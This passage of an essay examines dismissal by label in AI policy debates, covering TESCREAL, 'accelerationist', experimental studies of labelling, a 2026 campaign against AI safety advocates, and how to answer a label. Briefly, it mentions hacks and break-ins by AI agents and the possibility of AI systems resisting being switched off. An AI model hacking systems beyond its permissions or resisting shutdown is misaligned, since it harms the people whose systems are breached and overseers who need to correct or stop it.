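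James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further than Brennan and accuse Gebru and Torres of conspiracy thinking. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), a podcast episode with both men, introduces Hughes as director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They argue that the theory leaves out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. That is a good point about the history, but "conspiracy" is a poor label for the mistake. Defenders of the acronym reply that the overlaps are plain to see, since most of the seven terms apply to both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Gebru and Torres describe a network of people who publish their views and work together openly, so even if the theory is unfair to them, it doesn't allege a secret plot.

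### When origins matter

If Gebru and Torres are right about the eugenicists, whether this counts against a belief depends on what else supports it. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but researchers still use their methods because they work and anyone can check the mathematics. People can also check the claim that an AI system might resist being switched off, by testing actual systems.

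The origin of a belief matters more when it is the main reason for holding the belief. If someone believes a story only because of a letter, and the letter turns out to be forged, they have lost their reason for believing it. Something similar can happen with values. If a person says that posthumans would be better than us, a critic can reasonably ask what "better" means and whether the answer includes an old ranking of people by intelligence. Knowing the history can help the critic know where to look for that assumption, but the critic still has to find it in the argument.

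Gebru and Torres also make an argument in the 2024 paper that doesn't depend on the history. They say that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety, so they recommend building systems for defined tasks. Yudkowsky could agree with much of that, even though he belongs to the bundle.

In October 2026, Wallens (2026) used the label in *Red Lines* to attack AI whistleblowers, saying that TESCREAL underpins current and former AI company employees' warnings about extinction. Wallens allows that individual motives vary but points to ideologies that have "inundated" the industry, which doesn't show that any particular whistleblower holds them. The definitions have also shifted, since Wallens describes extropianism as the belief that human cloning is the best way to improve humanity. Wallens asks some good questions, such as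 how the machines would kill everyone and why companies that fear this don't shut their systems down. The whistleblowers and the companies should answer these questions, whatever their ideology. TESCREAL has some use as a description of shared assumptions, but it fails at the second and third steps as a reason to disbelieve a warning.

### "Accelerationist"

The British theorist Benjamin Noys brought the word "accelerationist" into political theory around 2010. He took it from a novel by Roger Zelazny and used it to criticize thinkers who believed that the way beyond capitalism was to intensify it. The philosopher Nick Land, who had taken a more extreme position at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and welcomed runaway capitalism for its own sake, became the person most associated with the term. In the 2010s white supremacists adopted it for a strategy of using terrorism and murder to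 make society collapse. In 2022 a group of technology enthusiasts began calling themselves "effective accelerationists", a play on effective altruism. They want faster technological progress, above all in AI.

Andreessen accepts the label "accelerationist". His manifesto of October 2023 contains the words "We believe in accelerationism" and names Land among its "patron saints". In August 2025 his firm posted a friendly podcast conversation on the subject, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025). So he is an accelerationist in the technological sense. He wants more growth, so he doesn't share the far-right version's hateful aim of collapse. His admiration for Land is a reason to examine Land's influence on him closely, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

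His main argument is that AI will save lives, so anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. A critic can reply that about 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion of us by one percentage point. Whether a delay would reduce the risk that much is open to dispute, but both sides can argue about it without using the word "accelerationist".

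Some people get the label for much less. *Against TESCREALISM* criticizes careless labels, yet it says that the view advocated by the inventor Ray Kurzweil "seems to be accelerationist". Kurzweil is best known for *predicting* that technological progress will speed up. He is enthusiastic about AI, and in 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. But his objections were that the letter's criterion was too vague and that rivals who ignored the pause would get ahead, and he said more tailored measures could address the safety concerns.

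The label fits even less well when someone opposes only a single rule. Suppose a legislator votes for a bill that requires safety testing but against one that would license AI developers, because she thinks licensing would keep small companies out of the market. An opponent who calls her an accelerationist, in the effective accelerationists' sense, implies that she wants AI to move faster, which her votes don't show. Listeners who know the word from news reports about terrorism may think something worse of her, without learning whether the licensing bill was a good idea.

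## What labels do to listeners, and how to answer one

Schopenhauer assumed that an audience becomes suspicious of whatever a speaker puts in a category it hates. Researchers have tested this with several labels and often found little or no effect on what people believe.

### Experiments on "conspiracy theory"

The psychologist Michael Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, tested whether calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less. He asked 150 Americans online to rate how likely various claims were. Some were speculative, such as the claim that the government commits acts of terrorism on its own soil and disguises its involvement. Others were true, such as the claim that it had performed mind-control experiments on its citizens. One group read that these were "conspiracy theories" and the other that they were "ideas". The speculative claims averaged 2.46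 out of 5 in both groups. The true ones scored slightly higher when called conspiracy theories, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Those participants may have made up their minds years earlier, so Wood invented a scandal for a second experiment. He showed 802 Americans a news article in which Canada's governing party denied misusing public money to fund its re-election. The headline mentioned "Conspiracy Theories" for about half of them and "Corruption Allegations" for the rest. Belief in the accusations averaged 4.81 out of 7 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. That difference could also be due to chance, and the label is unlikely to have lowered belief by more than about a quarter of a point.

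Wood had expected the label to work. He suggests that readers may have thought the story was ordinary corruption, whatever the headline called it. They also answered anonymously, so nobody risked looking foolish in front of friends. And reading a phrase in one headline is much less exposure than hearing a label repeated for months.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 people and more questions, such as whether others would ridicule someone for believing the claim. Only one of 14 comparisons showed a difference, which is about what chance would produce. Afterwards they asked participants which term the questions had used, and 42 people in the "ideas" group answered "conspiracy theories". If people supply the label themselves, including it in the questions adds little. Excluding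 everyone who misremembered the term still showed no effect, but someone can remember reading "idea" and still have thought "conspiracy theory" at the time.

Douglas and colleagues then tested whether disbelieving a claim leads people to call it a conspiracy theory. Among 199 British students, those who believed a claim less were a little more likely to use the label. Two experiments, with 150 and 151 Americans, compared more and less plausible claims. In one pair, the Malaysian government was alleged to be hiding the truth about flight MH370, which vanished in 2014: either North Korea had hijacked it or, less plausibly, a black hole had consumed it. Participants were more willing to call the less plausible claims conspiracy theories.

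So the label may be better evidence of what the speaker already thinks than of what the listener will think next. The black hole story may also be a more typical conspiracy theory than the hijacking, and these experiments can't fully separate the effect of typicality from that of disbelief. A planned experiment with French adults, *Labeling (Mis)information*, should help, because it will randomly vary whom a claim accuses and the politics of its source.

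A harsher wording seemed to have more effect in a later survey of 1,000 American adults about the Kennedy assassination. When the statement was that people besides Lee Harvey Oswald had been involved, 48% strongly supported the idea. Another group saw a statement dismissing the idea as an unjustified belief and just another conspiracy theory, and 30% of them strongly supported it. But the word "unjustified" may explain part of the difference. Believers also had to disagree with the second statement, whereas they could agree with the first. Many people tend to agree with survey statements, which would lower the figure even if the label had no effect.

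A label could also silence people without changing their minds. A politician who fears stigma, for example, may stop making a claim they still believe. Douglas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which French internet users had to write either in defence or in criticism of conspiracy theories about the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting. Those who had to defend the theories were more afraid of social exclusion. Both groups saw the term "conspiracy theories", so the experiment is better evidence that the beliefs carry a stigma than that the label adds to it.

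### "Socialist" and "extremist"

Ozer et al. (2022) studied the label "socialist", which Donald Trump's 2020 campaign used against the Democrats. They asked 800 Americans about social security, welfare and free college, after telling some that these policies were popular in socialist countries and others that they were popular in capitalist ones. Support for the policies was almost identical in the two groups.

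Ozer et al. then showed 530 people a made-up article criticising the US stimulus bill passed during the Covid-19 pandemic. One version blamed the bill's faults on socialism, and the other blamed capitalism. People who liked socialism had an 18% chance of calling the criticism fair when it blamed socialism and an 82% chance when it blamed capitalism. People who disliked socialism leaned the other way. The wording hardly changed anyone's approval, but Ozer et al. measured approval by asking about the government's whole response to the virus. A Republican president led that response, so party loyalty may have hidden a small effect.

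The label "extremist" was more effective. Nelson, Gwiasda and Lyons (2011), in *Vilification and Values*, studied attitudes to a golf club in Augusta, Georgia, that admitted only men. According to Ohio State University's *Want To Defeat A Proposed Public Policy?* (2011), 233 students read an essay arguing that the Masters Tournament should leave the club unless the club changed its rules. Depending on the version, the essay attributed the proposal to "citizens", to "feminists", or to "radical feminists" and "extremists". Students who read the "extremists" version were less likely to support moving the tournament or admitting women.

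In a second experiment, with 116 students, 42% ranked equal opportunity as the most important value at stake when the proposal came from citizens, compared with 32% when it came from extremists. If the three groups of students were of equal size, that gap is about four students. The extremist version of the essay also claimed that the supporters wanted to abolish separate changing rooms and toilets for men and women, which may have mattered more than the word "extremist".

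These results suggest that a label does more damage when attached to people than to a claim. Wood had a similar idea, observing that many films have heroes who expose a conspiracy, but that films usually portray "conspiracy theorists" as paranoid.

None of these experiments used "doomer" or "effective altruist", and their results may not carry over to those labels. Most Americans already have feelings about socialism, but many have never heard of effective altruism, so a speaker would have to teach them to dislike it before the label could discredit an opponent.

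### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he was resigning from the AI company Anthropic. The thread received more than 173 million views, and weeks of news coverage of AI risks followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace" the development of its most advanced systems, and chip stocks fell.

Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes the US government's reaction. President Trump told the head of Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said organisations linked to effective altruism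 belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.

The links to effective altruism are partly real. Scribner notes that groups connected to the movement have funded AI safety work for years, and that *Time* found deep ties to it among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. One funder, Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which suggests that it did not oppose AI development.

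The administration also argues, without needing the label, that a slowdown would put America at risk of falling behind China. If the US slows down and China doesn't, the world may get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a slowdown that China joins, and it is no reason to think that AI is safe. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax", because if AI is so powerful that losing the race would be a disaster, then whether anyone can control it is at least a reasonable question.

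### Who spread the labels

Tyler Johnston tried to measure the campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He is a participant in this dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to behave more responsibly. With the help of AI tools, he used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and another criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Posts of all nine kinds spiked just after Coxon's resignation.

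Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry, among them Andreessen's investment firm. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think companies exaggerate the dangers to advertise their products.

The timing is consistent with a coordinated campaign, but also with many people reacting to the same news. Johnston was looking for accounts that promoted the backlash, so his collection can't show what share of the whole debate they made up. Not all nine lines are attacks by label. One, that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument and may be right.

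Johnston admits that well-funded groups also promote worries about AI, and concludes that both sides can be accused of running a paid influence campaign. This fairly answers anyone who thinks funding discredits only the other side. But if pointing to a safety group's donors doesn't refute its argument, the same is true of pointing to an investor's money to dismiss the reply.

### Whether opinion moved

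Johnston thinks the effort is working "in many ways" and points out that the White House has joined in, which is evidence about politicians. For the public, he cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI became more salient in a week than it had in the past year, but people can pay more attention to an issue without taking either side.

Other polls measure opinion but don't show whether the campaign changed it. A Quinnipiac poll found that more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development. According to *The Economist*, most people who are familiar with effective altruism's principles support it, but they may not be typical of the voters the campaign was targeting.

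Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 on whether they had heard of effective altruism and what they thought of it. Asking the same questions again would show whether opinion had changed, though other events could also have caused the change. Researchers have to allow for bluffing, since 8% of people in one such survey claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

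People can dislike effective altruism without sharing the administration's view. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) attacks the movement from the left. He thinks it began as an attempt to improve charitable giving and turned into something much stranger. But he also rejects the claim that effective altruists are using AI fears to help "globalists" seize power, calling it a conspiracy theory. Trump had already used the same word, writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. Futrelle suggests that Trump was mainly worried about the stock market. He may be right, but we can't judge from Trump's motive whether slowing AI down is a good idea.

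### How to answer a label

Suppose a senator proposes requiring AI companies to report any break-in by one of their AI agents, and an opponent says, "That's just effective altruism." The senator can answer in four steps.

1. Restate the claim without the label. The bill would make companies report break-ins within three days. The senator should leave out flattering labels too, such as "common-sense safety".
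2. Concede membership where it is true. If a group funded by effective altruists helped to write the bill, the senator should say so. Denying it would be the same trap as denying that King broke the law. If there is no link, one sentence is enough to say that.
3. Ask which refutation the opponent means, and whether it reaches this claim. The opponent may be thinking of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was the movement's best-known supporter until his conviction for fraud. His crimes are a reason to doubt the movement's judgement of people, but no reason to keep break-ins secret. If the opponent answers that the reports would help Chinese competitors, that is a real objection and the senator should reply to it.
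4. Return to the evidence. How many break-ins have there been, how did the companies handle them, and what would reporting cost?

The experiments above didn't test replies. But if people often use a label because they already disbelieve the claim, persuading them to withdraw the label probably won't change their minds, so the third step is to ask why they disbelieve it. It would be the same mistake in reverse for the senator to list the bill's popular supporters. Listeners do seem to care who is behind a policy, but a popular supporter doesn't make a bill good.

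### Singer's reply

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, answered the Defense Department's post on 20 October. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) contains both good answers and plain counter-attacks.

Singer quotes an internal White House memo accusing the movement of "putting shrimp over families", presumably a reference to its work on animal welfare. He replies that the charity evaluator GiveWell has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save over 340,000 lives. That answers the charge, at least if families abroad count. A nationalist may say that American families should come first. Singer argues that anyone walking past a shallow pond would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child, and that people in rich countries can save children just as surely by paying for malaria nets. A nationalist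 can deny that the two cases are alike, but would then be arguing about ethics instead of repeating a slogan.

Singer also answers the charge of promoting "AI doom". He says that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what we want, and he points to recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The hacks are good evidence for that warning, but much weaker evidence that AI will wipe us out. He adds that he is not an "AI doomer" himself. This may be true, but it doesn't defend people who do expect a catastrophe, and it suggests there is something wrong with being a doomer.

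In other sentences, Singer only attacks the accuser. He compares Trump's approval rating with Nixon's after Watergate, blames the administration's cuts to foreign aid for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and complains about tax cuts for the wealthy. He writes that those who attack effective altruists "reveal more about themselves" than about their targets. The aid cuts matter a great deal, but a government that is wrong about aid can still be right about AI. The polling he cites on public concern about AI is more relevant because it answers the suggestion that such worries are un-American, though it doesn't show that they are justified.

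Singer never mentions China, although competition with China is the administration's main argument. He could have cut the approval rating and used the space to say whether he wants America to slow down alone, and if not, how anyone would check that China was slowing down too.

### What a fair labeller owes the listener

Someone who uses a category fairly should be ready to explain, if asked, what they mean by it, what is wrong with it and why they think this claim has the same fault. An engineer can dismiss a perpetual motion machine in a few words, as long as he can name the law it breaks. A speaker who is relying only on a base rate should say "most forecasts like this have failed" instead of implying that somebody has refuted this one.

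Sacks could meet this standard with "Doomer Industrial Complex" if he named the organisations and the rules they want, and explained what harm those rules would do. He already has part of an explanation, since according to Futrelle he thinks companies like Anthropic talk about safety so that regulation will hurt their competitors. Anyone can check this against a particular bill. If a company with ten employees would have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic, the complaint has some force, whatever the listener thinks of effective altruism.

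### Naming the trick

In his discussion of stratagem 2, Schopenhauer wishes every trick had a short and fitting name, so that people could immediately reproach anyone who used it. A name would be useful for stratagem 32, because explaining what is wrong with calling something a cult takes much longer than calling it one.

But calling a remark "stratagem 32" can also be a dismissal by label, if the speaker doesn't show that the remark is a dishonest trick. The inventor could say it to the engineer, and he would be wrong, because both of the engineer's assumptions are true. People are also more likely to notice the trick when an opponent uses it than when a friend does.

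Anyone who answers a label by naming the stratagem should also say which of its assumptions fails. "This bill has nothing to do with effective altruism" denies that the label applies, which an opponent can check. "Effective altruists happen to be right about this" denies that the label discredits the claim, and an opponent can argue with that.
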